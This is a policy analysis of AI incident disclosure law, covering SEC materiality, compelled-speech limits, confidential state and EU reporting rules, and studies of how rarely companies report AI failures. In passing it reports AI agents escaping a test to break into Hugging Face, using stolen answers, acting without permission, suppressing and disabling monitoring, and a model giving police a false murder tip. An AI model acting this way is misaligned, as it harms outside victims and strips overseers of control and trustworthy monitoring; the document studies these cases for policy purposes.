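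A list of safety incidents would fit into this statement, and OpenAI, whose main business is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, could publish one while still unlisted. But two years is a long time to wait, and the statute does not require the company to publish the statement. Only stockholders can sue over a failure to balance the public's interests against their own, so Hugging Face could not sue as a victim. In a listed company, stockholders who sue must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are ordinary corporations, so the duty does not apply to them.

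### The objection that the SEC protects investors

Atkins's refusal to consider double materiality has a legal basis as well as a political one. Congress created the SEC to protect investors and keep markets fair. The SEC's statutes also mention the "public interest", but the Supreme Court held in a 1976 case about the Federal Power Commission that such words take their meaning from the purposes of the law they appear in and do not let an agency pursue the general welfare. If the SEC adopted a public-danger test on its own initiative, developers would have a good chance of overturning it in court. Even the agency's climate disclosure rule, which it justified by the needs of investors, met so much opposition that the SEC stopped defending it in March 2025.

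Congress can change the SEC's mandate, as it did for mines in section 1503. The SEC followed that section closely and chose to add little to it. Even so, Mary Jo White, then the SEC's chair, said in 2013 that she shared the aim of safer mines but questioned the use of securities law to achieve it. She worried that disclosure rules written for social purposes could distract investors and the SEC from what matters to investment decisions.

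The SEC's lack of expertise in judging whether a model is dangerous is a stronger objection to a general impact test than to a rule like Item 1.04. An impact test would require the SEC to review companies' judgements about that danger. Under Item 1.04, a mine inspector judges the danger, and the SEC only has to check that the company reported the inspector's finding accurately and on time.

Congress could also put the duty in an AI safety law, without involving the SEC. Every mine operator must report a death to MSHA immediately, whereas section 1503 covers only operators that file with the SEC. A publication duty in an AI law could likewise cover OpenAI before it lists. Developers would lose the familiar filing system and investors might pay less attention, but the people in danger could still be warned without a Form 8-K.

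### The First Amendment objection

The US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the government may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Other compelled statements must pass stricter tests, and many fail.

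*National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* concerned another part of the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 1502 required companies to investigate whether certain minerals in their products had financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Under the SEC's rule, some had to state in a report and on their websites that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In 2014 the federal appeal court in Washington struck down that requirement, saying it made a company "confess blood on its hands". The court reheard the case in 2015 and reached the same result by two votes to one, leaving the rest of the filing duty in place. The majority held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the statement was not part of advertising or product labelling, and that the phrase was also controversial.

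The Ninth Circuit has since ruled against two California laws on online platforms. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it held that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it reached a similar conclusion about a law requiring online businesses to assess how their services might harm children. The court objected that the state was forcing companies to give opinions on contested subjects. A developer could make the same argument against a duty to assess and publish the dangers its models pose to society, which is roughly what impact materiality requires.

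Other decisions favour disclosure. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled against a California law on pregnancy centres but said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit applied *Zauderer* to an SEC rule that made companies explain why they were buying back their own shares. It found no First Amendment violation, although it rejected the rule for other reasons. xAI has challenged, partly on free speech grounds, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

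The wording of an AI item would therefore matter. A filing that gave the date of an official order, the agency that issued it and the name of the model would be hard to call controversial, even if the developer thought the order was wrong. A report that a model had entered another company's systems would also be factual. But requiring the developer to declare that its model "endangers the public" would invite the objection that succeeded in the conflict-minerals case. Legislators could instead have the agency publish its own explanation of the danger and require the developer only to link to it. This would give the public a fuller warning without making the company endorse it.

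## The view that reports should go to authorities in confidence

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers, whether or not they are listed on a stock exchange, to report some serious incidents to a government office, which keeps the reports confidential. Supporters of this approach expect companies to tell officials things they would never tell the market. They also want to avoid publishing details that could help attackers, and they want reports to go first to someone who can act on the danger.

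### Why companies may reveal more in confidence

The usual model is an adverse-event system, in which a government body collects reports of harm from products already in use. American drug regulation has one of the oldest. In 1937 more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that nobody had tested for safety. Congress responded with a new drug law, and since 1962 companies have had to report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

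Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose a similar system for AI, because tests before release cannot reveal every way a model will fail. They argue that adverse-event reports leave managers less discretion than quarterly reports to the SEC, because an actual event triggers the former, while managers assess the company's risks themselves in the latter. But the proposal concerns products in use, so legislators would have to extend it to cover a model that fails during testing.

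The most admired confidential reporting system is in American aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and near-accidents to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, attribute the system's success to these protections and to the regulator's decision to involve the industry early.

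Many of the most useful reports concern near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. AI developers may also see many small failures before a serious one, as OpenAI did in the weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face. Few companies would choose to announce such failures to shareholders. Doctors are also wary of reporting, and in one survey 72 per cent said they would be more likely to report an incident if the report could not be used in court. Companies that fear lawsuits may keep fewer records, which leaves less to report.

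Most of this evidence concerns individuals who report voluntarily, such as pilots worried about losing a licence. Companies worry about regulators, lawsuits and competitors, and Wei and Heim found little research on whether anonymity matters when the law requires companies to report. They also warn that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because the threat of fines discourages honest reports and a promise of immunity makes it harder to punish the company responsible.

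An attempt to copy the aviation system for American railways went badly. NASA also ran the railway system, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join. Competition makes developers reluctant to share technical information, and the AI industry has almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

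Compulsory reports to an authority that can punish may still do some good. Wei and Heim cite a study of state laws that make companies report data breaches to attorneys general. These laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1 per cent, possibly because companies became more careful. This result does not show how frank the reports were. Gailmard and colleagues would make reports compulsory for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary for the rest. A company that reported promptly and openly would not be punished unless it had been wilfully negligent or had committed misconduct.

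The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, draws a similar line in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It defines information sharing as a continuing, voluntary exchange of warnings and lessons, and incident reporting as a formal notice to an authority after a particular event, usually because the law requires one. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum thinks near misses generally belong in the voluntary exchange, and it fears that companies will share less if each warning might create a legal duty to report.

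The forum also wants narrow definitions of a reportable incident, and deadlines that do not assume the company has found the cause. Its members would have to file the reports, so narrow definitions suit them. Under those definitions, the signs of trouble that OpenAI saw in May might have reached its competitors but no government. The request about deadlines is easier to accept. Anthropic rushed out an explanation of its models' break-ins in July and had to withdraw much of it in September. A short first notice, with a fuller account to follow, would make such withdrawals less likely.

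Confidential reports also let an agency warn the people in danger before attackers learn about a weakness. Gailmard and colleagues describe a pilot programme in which the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned more than 7,600 organisations about flaws in their systems, which led to the mitigation of more than three million vulnerabilities. An agency that knew how a rogue model had entered one company could warn others with the same flaw. But it would need enough skilled staff. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, when Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic.

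### What the laws require

The three state laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* sets out. It has four categories:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
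- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also involve the model doing one of several things, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

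The EU's AI Act instead covers "serious incidents" involving the most capable general-purpose models. Its Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets the reporting deadlines. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta has not, so it must show compliance another way.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
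|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Clock | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from deciding, or having reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours from having reason to believe that an incident has occurred | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
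| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | European AI Office |
| What becomes public | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 | No required publication of reports |
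| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The deadlines differ less in practice than they appear. OpenAI connected the intrusion at Hugging Face to its own models on 20 July 2026. If that counted as discovery and all these laws had applied, OpenAI would have had to report to New York by 23 July and to California by 4 August. It announced its role publicly on 21 July.

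State law and the EU code differ much more in what they require developers to report. A state report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. A developer that learns more may amend its report but need not. Under the EU code, a developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the chain of events, the root causes and the corrective measures.

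The EU rules are weaker on unreleased models. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The internal research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach would probably fall outside that definition, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, might not. The state laws cover unreleased models and require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

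The penalties also differ widely. A developer with €10 billion in turnover that fails to report an incident could be fined €300 million in Europe but only $1 million in California.

All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests. New York's exemption is in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), and Illinois's is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). But none of the states offers immunity in return for reporting. In Illinois, the report goes directly to the Attorney General, who can also seek the fines. The states have copied the aviation system's confidentiality but not its protection from punishment, which encourages pilots to be candid.

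Federal law could still displace these rules. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to limit state regulation of AI, and Government Technology reported that states that did not comply risked losing federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Congress had passed no comparable law by July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker complained to the Daily Herald and other reporters that it was unwilling to. The state laws let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead if the state formally accepts it as equivalent to its own. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits.

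Outsiders cannot yet tell whether any developer has filed a report. California's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027, and the reporting duties in New York and Illinois have not begun.

### Whether the Hugging Face breach was a critical safety incident

Three of the four categories require actual harm. The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined that category's conditions one by one in July.

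The models would have to have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They bypassed its restrictions and used stolen answers to complete its test, which might count as deceptive. But they may just have used every means available, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide their actions. Arnold and Llerena add that deception is hard to define when it depends on an AI agent's intentions.

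The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The breach began in an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking skills in a closed environment and apparently did not expect an attack on a real company. KQED wrote that the models were told to hack but "were not told to leave the building". Arnold and Llerena think this condition was arguably met.

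They consider the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. A model that can hack without human help could do more damage, but most improvements in a model's abilities somewhat increase the damage it could do. The breach itself was far less serious than an event that kills 50 people. They conclude that the state laws might not cover it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold.

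OpenAI's August report strengthened the case on catastrophic risk because the company accepted that its current models could cause loss-of-control incidents. Some agents had also knowingly acted without permission, but a model can do that without deceiving its developer, so it remained doubtful whether the first condition was met.

A later discovery at OpenAI fits the definition better. According to a California lawsuit described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Suppressing an alert is much closer to deceiving the developer than breaking into another company is. But OpenAI would not have to report it unless the behaviour also demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI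 would be the first to judge whether it did.

The Claude incidents were probably not reportable either. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless when they broke into outside systems, not that they had deceived Anthropic. Claude's false murder tip deceived the Philadelphia police but injured nobody. California's law has therefore probably missed most of the worst incidents that developers disclosed in its first year.

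Arnold and Llerena think the fourth category is backwards. A developer must establish that its model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has increased before it has to file, but reports are meant to help the authorities find out such things.

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have given developers 72 hours to report certain incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Developers could still have disputed whether the risk had increased, but nobody would have had to prove deception. Wiener told Pho that Newsom made a mistake in choosing the narrower law.

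### Arnold and Llerena's reforms

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events likely to change what governments or the public understand about AI risk. These could include unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. The theft of a model or loss of control over one would count even if it hurt nobody. They particularly emphasise unreleased models, which are often more capable than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards. They want regulators to have the power to revise the list as some kinds of event become familiar and others emerge.

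This trigger would easily have covered the Hugging Face breach, but it is vaguer than the present one. The Frontier Model Forum would object that agencies might receive too many trivial reports. Arnold and Llerena address this by keeping most reports short and reserving heavier duties for a narrower group of incidents. The risk of too many reports also seems small because there are so few frontier developers. By comparison, the aviation system has averaged roughly 40,000 reports a year since 1975.

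Serious events would require longer reports. Arnold and Llerena list what officials should be able to find out, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had, how long detection took, and whether the harm was continuing. They also want agencies to have investigative powers, since nobody can put every useful question on a form in advance.

To limit the burden, they would let a company that is still dealing with an incident send a simple notice first and the details later. Less urgent matters could go into periodic reports. They also warn against making the duty to report depend on a company's own risk assessments unless the law sets minimum standards for those assessments, because a company could otherwise avoid reporting a danger by not looking for it.

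Arnold and Llerena's last group of reforms concerns who reads the reports. A state agency with limited authority can do little about a threat to national security, yet some state laws restrict the sharing of assessments of internal use. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to pass important findings to governors, legislatures, the federal government and close allies, and to warn vulnerable companies and the public where appropriate. They favour confidentiality for trade secrets and other sensitive information but do not want everything kept secret.

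There is some support for changing SB 53. In August, OpenAI said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). By December, California lawmakers wanted to review the law less than a year after it took effect, according to *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026).

### How little outsiders would learn

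The main objection to confidential reporting is that the public and outside experts learn very little from it. If SB 53 had covered the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI had disclosed nothing beyond its report, officials would have received a date and a short description, and the public would have waited until 2027 for an anonymised summary. The state reporting duties would not have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face.

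If the breach had been reported only in confidence, officials would also have lost the help of people outside government, who would not have known about it. Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts quickly analysed the breach and asked what OpenAI had left out, and that many of the questions came from employees of OpenAI and its competitors.

Drug safety has a longer record of contributions from outsiders. The FDA publishes its database of adverse events, and researchers have searched it for unnoticed dangerous drug interactions. RADAR, an academic project, found some serious drug reactions faster than the FDA did alone. Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 American reporting systems and found that all gave the public at least some access to the data. Even the aviation system releases anonymised reports. These precedents are good evidence for protecting the people who report, but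 not for keeping the events secret.

Supporters of confidentiality can answer that the public will get the yearly summaries, and that agencies can issue warnings when people need them sooner. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year and publish a redacted copy of the audit. Developers can still publish more, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. A confidential report may also contain more information than a public announcement edited by lawyers who fear lawsuits.

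But anonymity works much better for pilots than for AI developers. Thousands of pilots might have made a particular mistake, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. Readers would recognise OpenAI in an anonymised account of models that escaped from a test and broke into a platform for sharing AI models. To hide the company's identity, the state would have to remove most of the details that make the account useful.

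The authorities have also struggled to get information. In August, 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI about the breach, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November California sued the company, alleging that it was a public nuisance and had misled people about safety. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reported that the state also accused OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. OpenAI told Boone that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with the Attorney General.

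Supporters of confidential reporting could argue that the dispute shows authorities need stronger powers to demand information. But the attorneys general knew what to ask about only because Hugging Face and OpenAI had made the breach public.

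## Whether a share-price test catches serious safety failures

Supporters of existing securities law expect a serious enough AI failure to cost the developer money, which would make it information that investors need. If they are wrong, little else in US law ensures that the public learns of such failures. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no broad US law requires developers to tell the public about dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

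### The price of a small chance of disaster

An incident that does little damage can still matter because of what it reveals about the future. Suppose it shows that a model could cause a disaster with probability p. The disaster would cost the developer D in its own losses and cost outsiders H, and the developer would have to pay a share s of the outsiders' losses in damages and fines. If the company's market value is V, the news should lower its share price by roughly this fraction:

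p × (D + s × H) / V

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer faces a 2 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost it $10 billion and outsiders $800 billion, and that it would have to pay 5 per cent of the outsiders' losses. Its total loss would be $50 billion, so its expected loss is $1 billion, or 0.07 per cent of a company worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's value when it began trading. The expected loss to everyone, including the company, is $16.2 billion, so shareholders would bear only about 6 per cent of it.

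Shareholders can lose no more than they have invested, so their loss cannot exceed V, however large the disaster. Once the disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, the fraction above becomes p × V / V, which is p. A 2 per cent chance of disaster can therefore lower the price by at most 2 per cent through this channel, even if the disaster would kill a million people. ASX's rule of thumb treats a price movement of 5 per cent or less as a sign that news was not material.

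| Change to the example | Shareholders' expected loss | Fall in share price |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | 0.07% |
| Probability of 10% instead of 2% | $5 billion | 0.3% |
| Company pays for all the harm to outsiders | $16.2 billion | 1.1% |
| Disaster bankrupts the company | $30 billion | 2% |
| Company is worth $100 billion | $1 billion | 1% |
| Company is worth $10 billion | $0.2 billion | 2% |

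The third row shows that even if the developer had to pay for every dollar of harm, the news would move its share price by only about 1 per cent. Heavier liability, such as bigger fines, might make the company more careful, but this incident would still not meet ASX's threshold.

The formula may even overstate the effect, because p should be the increase over the probability investors had already assumed. Anthropic warned investors of a catastrophic incident in its listing prospectus, so the share price may already reflect some of that danger.

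The formula may also understate the importance of the news. American law has no percentage threshold, and a reasonable investor might well want to know about a one-in-fifty chance of losing everything, even if the price would barely move. The formula assumes that investors care only about their average loss, but they particularly dislike shares that could collapse at the same time as everything else they own, and an $800 billion disaster would hurt many other listed companies.

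*The Social Risks* (2026) provides some evidence that markets price AI risks in this way. The paper compares companies with high and low ESG scores, which rate their environmental, social and governance practices, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Over two weeks the low-scoring companies did 4 percentage points worse, after allowing for how much AI might improve their productivity. The difference came mainly from the social part of the score, especially data privacy and security. Option prices also indicated that investors were more concerned about large falls, which suggests that they wanted a higher return for bearing the risk. This is a fairly large effect, but it followed the arrival of a new technology that affected many companies at once, so it does not show whether investors would react to one company's report of a failed test.

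### When an incident costs the company money at once

A serious incident can also hurt a developer long before any disaster. Customers may leave, a regulator may impose new rules, or the company may have to withdraw a product. These losses can be far more likely than a catastrophe. If an incident created an even chance of losing customers who account for 12 per cent of the company's value, the share price should fall by about 6 per cent. A company worth $1.5 trillion would lose about $90 billion in market value.

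A fall in share price has little to do with how dangerous an incident was. In February 2023 Google published a promotional video in which its chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer about which telescope first photographed a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value the next day because investors worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft and OpenAI. The mistake endangered nobody, and the AI Incident Database's *Google shareholders* page lists the shareholders as the harmed party.

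Other research also suggests that investors look mainly at revenue and competition. In *Measuring AI Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, Campos Martins found that the events that moved AI companies' shares separately from the wider market were acquisitions, product launches, new versions, and regulation or policy. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) looks at news from February 2026 about AI agents that could speed up the modernisation of companies' systems. Trading volume rose even among companies in the comparison group, but the sharpest price falls hit the service vendors whose revenue the technology most directly threatened. That analysis is exploratory, and neither paper set out to study safety failures.

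A break-in by a model could even raise the company's share price. It shows that the model can do difficult work unaided, and some investors may give that more weight than the harm to the victim.

### How share prices have reacted to AI failures

Researchers usually use an event study to measure how news affects a company's share price. They estimate how the shares would have moved that day given the movement of the wider market, and attribute any difference from the actual movement to the news. In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) did this for 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. On average, the failures reduced the companies' value, and the reductions were larger in recent years.

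Two of their other findings support the arithmetic above. Small companies' shares fell more than large companies' did, as expected if similar losses are divided by a smaller V. Inaccurate results cost companies more than safety failures, which cost more than breaches of privacy or fairness. This order makes commercial sense because customers pay for accuracy, but a rule meant to reveal danger would rank safety failures first.

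*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) found a much larger effect, an average abnormal loss of 21.04 per cent. But it covered only five American firms, so one or two very large losses could account for most of the average. The loss for the financial industry as a whole was 0.13 per cent over three days.

The break-ins of 2026 provide no direct test, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares when it disclosed them. The market did react to safety warnings that September. The Nasdaq index fell 147 points on 14 September after AI executives called for slower development, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). Free Press Journal's *AI Stocks Tumble In Asian Markets After Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs Warn* reported falls at chipmakers and at SoftBank, which owns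 part of OpenAI. ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market?* (2026) reported that by the end of that week some analysts were describing the renewed scrutiny of AI as a risk to the stock market. Investors may have feared a catastrophe, but a slowdown would also reduce sales of chips and AI services, and the price falls alone are not enough to tell the two fears apart.

Now that Anthropic is listed, researchers can watch how its shares respond to the next incident, but a small response will be very hard to detect. On 20 November, their second day of trading, the shares were down 6 per cent before the market opened (Reuters, *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*, 2026). They fell by as much as 12 per cent that morning during a wider sell-off (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Slide 12% as AI Stock Rout Spreads Across Global Markets*, 2026). The 12 per cent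 fall was more than 150 times the 0.07 per cent fall in the example. If the shares typically moved 3 per cent a day for unrelated reasons, a researcher would need about 8,000 similar incidents to distinguish an average effect of 0.07 per cent from those movements.

Comparing a company's share price with the wider market can also understate an incident's effect. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) points out that AI news about one company can move its whole industry, and sometimes the market. If an incident at Anthropic also pulls down the benchmark index, researchers will subtract part of the effect they are trying to measure.

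Earlier risk warnings may also soften the reaction. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2026 article by Jiang and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence: Problems and bias*, which found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have already allowed for the danger, or the companies that write the most warnings may differ in other ways, such as being larger. Either way, this is a problem for a share-price test, because a developer that warns investors about every conceivable disaster may have fewer actual incidents that count as price-sensitive.

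### Which harms company filings warn about

In November 2026 Allmendinger and colleagues published a comparison of AI incidents with what companies had told investors. They collected 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026 from three public databases, and 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. Most of the incidents involved no company that files with the SEC. For 1,901 of the others, the researchers had filings from both before and after the incident.

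The researchers sorted the incidents and the companies' risk warnings into the same 24 types of risk, then checked whether each company had warned about the relevant type before the incident and in its next filing. A filing did not have to mention the incident itself. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The researchers counted this incident as covered because Alphabet had already disclosed a risk of that type. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60 to 80 per cent. The researchers counted this incident as missed because Alphabet's filings did not disclose that type of risk before or after it.

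Of the 1,901 incidents, 950 were of a type that the company never disclosed. In 845 cases the company warned of the risk both before and after the incident, in 99 it added the warning only afterwards, and in seven it dropped an existing warning.

Coverage depended heavily on who was harmed. The filings covered 67 per cent of system failures, such as malfunctions, false answers and security flaws, but only 2 per cent of what the researchers call social system harms, which include disinformation, surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem and the concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues think this is because most system failures harm the company directly. The filings also covered some incidents of discrimination and privacy breaches, though fewer than half. These harm other people, but the victims can complain or sue, whereas hardly anyone can sue over damage to public debate.

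The researchers also found signs that company size matters. Amazon had a relevant warning in force for only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of its 72. The researchers suggest that a single incident may be too small to be material at a company that large, especially if AI is not its main business.

Neither headline figure is a good fit for a model that escapes from a test. The 2 per cent figure concerns slow, widespread harms, and the 67 per cent figure mostly concerns products that do not work properly. The risk of AI-related cyberattacks and weapons is a closer match, and more companies now mention it in their filings. Only one company had disclosed it by the end of 2022, but 45 per cent had done so by the third quarter of 2026. A study like this one might therefore count a repeat of the Hugging Face breach as covered, even if the developer never told investors that it had happened.

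Coverage has improved quickly. The share of incidents whose risk type went undisclosed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. For system failures, it fell from 61 per cent in 2016–19 to 19 per cent in 2024–26. For social system harms, it barely changed, from 99 per cent before 2024 to 96 per cent since.

Much of the improvement came from a general rush to mention AI. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* reports that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their annual reports rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024. In the S&P 500, the share calling AI a material risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025, according to The Conference Board's *AI risks disclosure 2025*. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 cases of a company starting to warn about a new type of AI risk, only 6 per cent of them within a year of an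 incident of that type at the same company. More than a quarter came in the first three months of 2024, the first season of annual reports after a full year of ChatGPT. Companies seem to have learned what to write mostly from public discussion of AI rather than from their own failures.

The warnings are also often vague. The researchers checked a sample of covered incidents and found that almost half of the matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. Microsoft's remark that "AI algorithms may be flawed" was enough to cover false answers from its Bing chatbot. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 per cent.

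The language model Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every incident and filing passage, and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rechecked some of them. A human coder labelled 100 incidents and 100 passages and agreed closely with Opus, with scores of 0.92 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is reassuring, but the human sample was small for such a large dataset, and two models from the same developer may make similar mistakes.

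The choice of categories matters more. Using seven broad types of risk instead of 24 lowers the share of missed incidents only to 42 per cent, but it lowers the share of missed social system harms from 98 to 58 per cent. Allmendinger and colleagues defend the narrower types because, under the broad ones, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would also count as a warning about damage to the information ecosystem. This choice is sensible, but the finding that about half of all incidents were missed depends on it less than the finding about social harms does.

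The researchers also had no data on what the incidents cost. If a company never mentioned a type of harm, the harm may have cost it nothing, in which case the financial test worked as intended. Or the harm may have been expensive and the company kept quiet. The researchers lean towards the first explanation, because companies disclose more when victims can make them pay.

### How rarely companies report the incident itself

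A report that something has gone wrong is much more useful than a warning that it might. To find such reports, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 incidents from one public database to 21 American listed companies and searched each company's annual, quarterly and Form 8-K filings for the following 12 months.

Companies identified the incident itself in only four cases, or 1.3 per cent, and mentioned a resulting lawsuit or investigation in three more. For 278 incidents, the filings contained only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and that language matched both in just 84 of them. The researchers found nothing related for the remaining 22.

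Large costs and legal proceedings explain most of the seven exceptions. Zillow, a property company, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that had bought and sold homes using an algorithm that priced them badly. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring charge after a pedestrian was badly injured and Cruise suspended its operations. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or harmful content, and none of the 57 errors by generative AI, appeared in a filing in this way.

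Companies reported 2 of the 42 severe incidents and 4 of the 215 with limited harm. The apparent link between severity and disclosure is weak, but with only seven reported cases, the study could hardly have detected a link unless the reporting rate for severe incidents had reached about 13 per cent. Chincholikar and Chawla also found no report for any of the 58 incidents in which the company had developed the system but somebody else had used it. This would be worrying for a rule aimed at developers, but they treat it as a hypothesis because so few companies reported anything.

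The main result is more reliable, because the two researchers fixed their method in advance and, when they read every relevant filing for 40 of the unreported incidents, found no disclosure that their search had missed. But they searched only SEC filings, so they would have counted a company as silent if it announced an incident only on its website. They also stress that silence was not necessarily unlawful. Many of the incidents were probably immaterial, and the newspapers had already reported them.

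Both studies are limited because their databases rely heavily on press coverage, so they contain few of the internal model failures that a disclosure duty is meant to reveal. Companies have less reason to volunteer a failure that no journalist knows about, which suggests that they disclose such failures even less often, but nobody has measured the rate.

### What the four views can take from this, and what would settle it

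People who think existing law is enough can point to the rapid growth in warnings about system failures and to evidence that investors punish companies for some AI failures. They can also argue that most of the undisclosed incidents did not matter to shareholders, and that securities law only promises disclosure of what does. Their position is weakest on rare disasters, because the share price leaves out most of the expected harm.

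Chincholikar and Chawla's 1.3 per cent figure strengthens the case for an AI-incident item. Companies already write a lot about AI risk in general, and the item would make them describe particular events. But if the trigger for reporting is still financial, the item might add little beyond cases like Zillow and Cruise, which appeared in filings anyway.

The strongest arguments for impact materiality are the arithmetic and the gap between 67 and 2 per cent. Supporters should be careful with the gap, because a duty to report incidents within days would not suit disinformation or the concentration of power, which build up over years and often have no clear starting date. The arithmetic is the better argument for a case such as a model breaking into another company.

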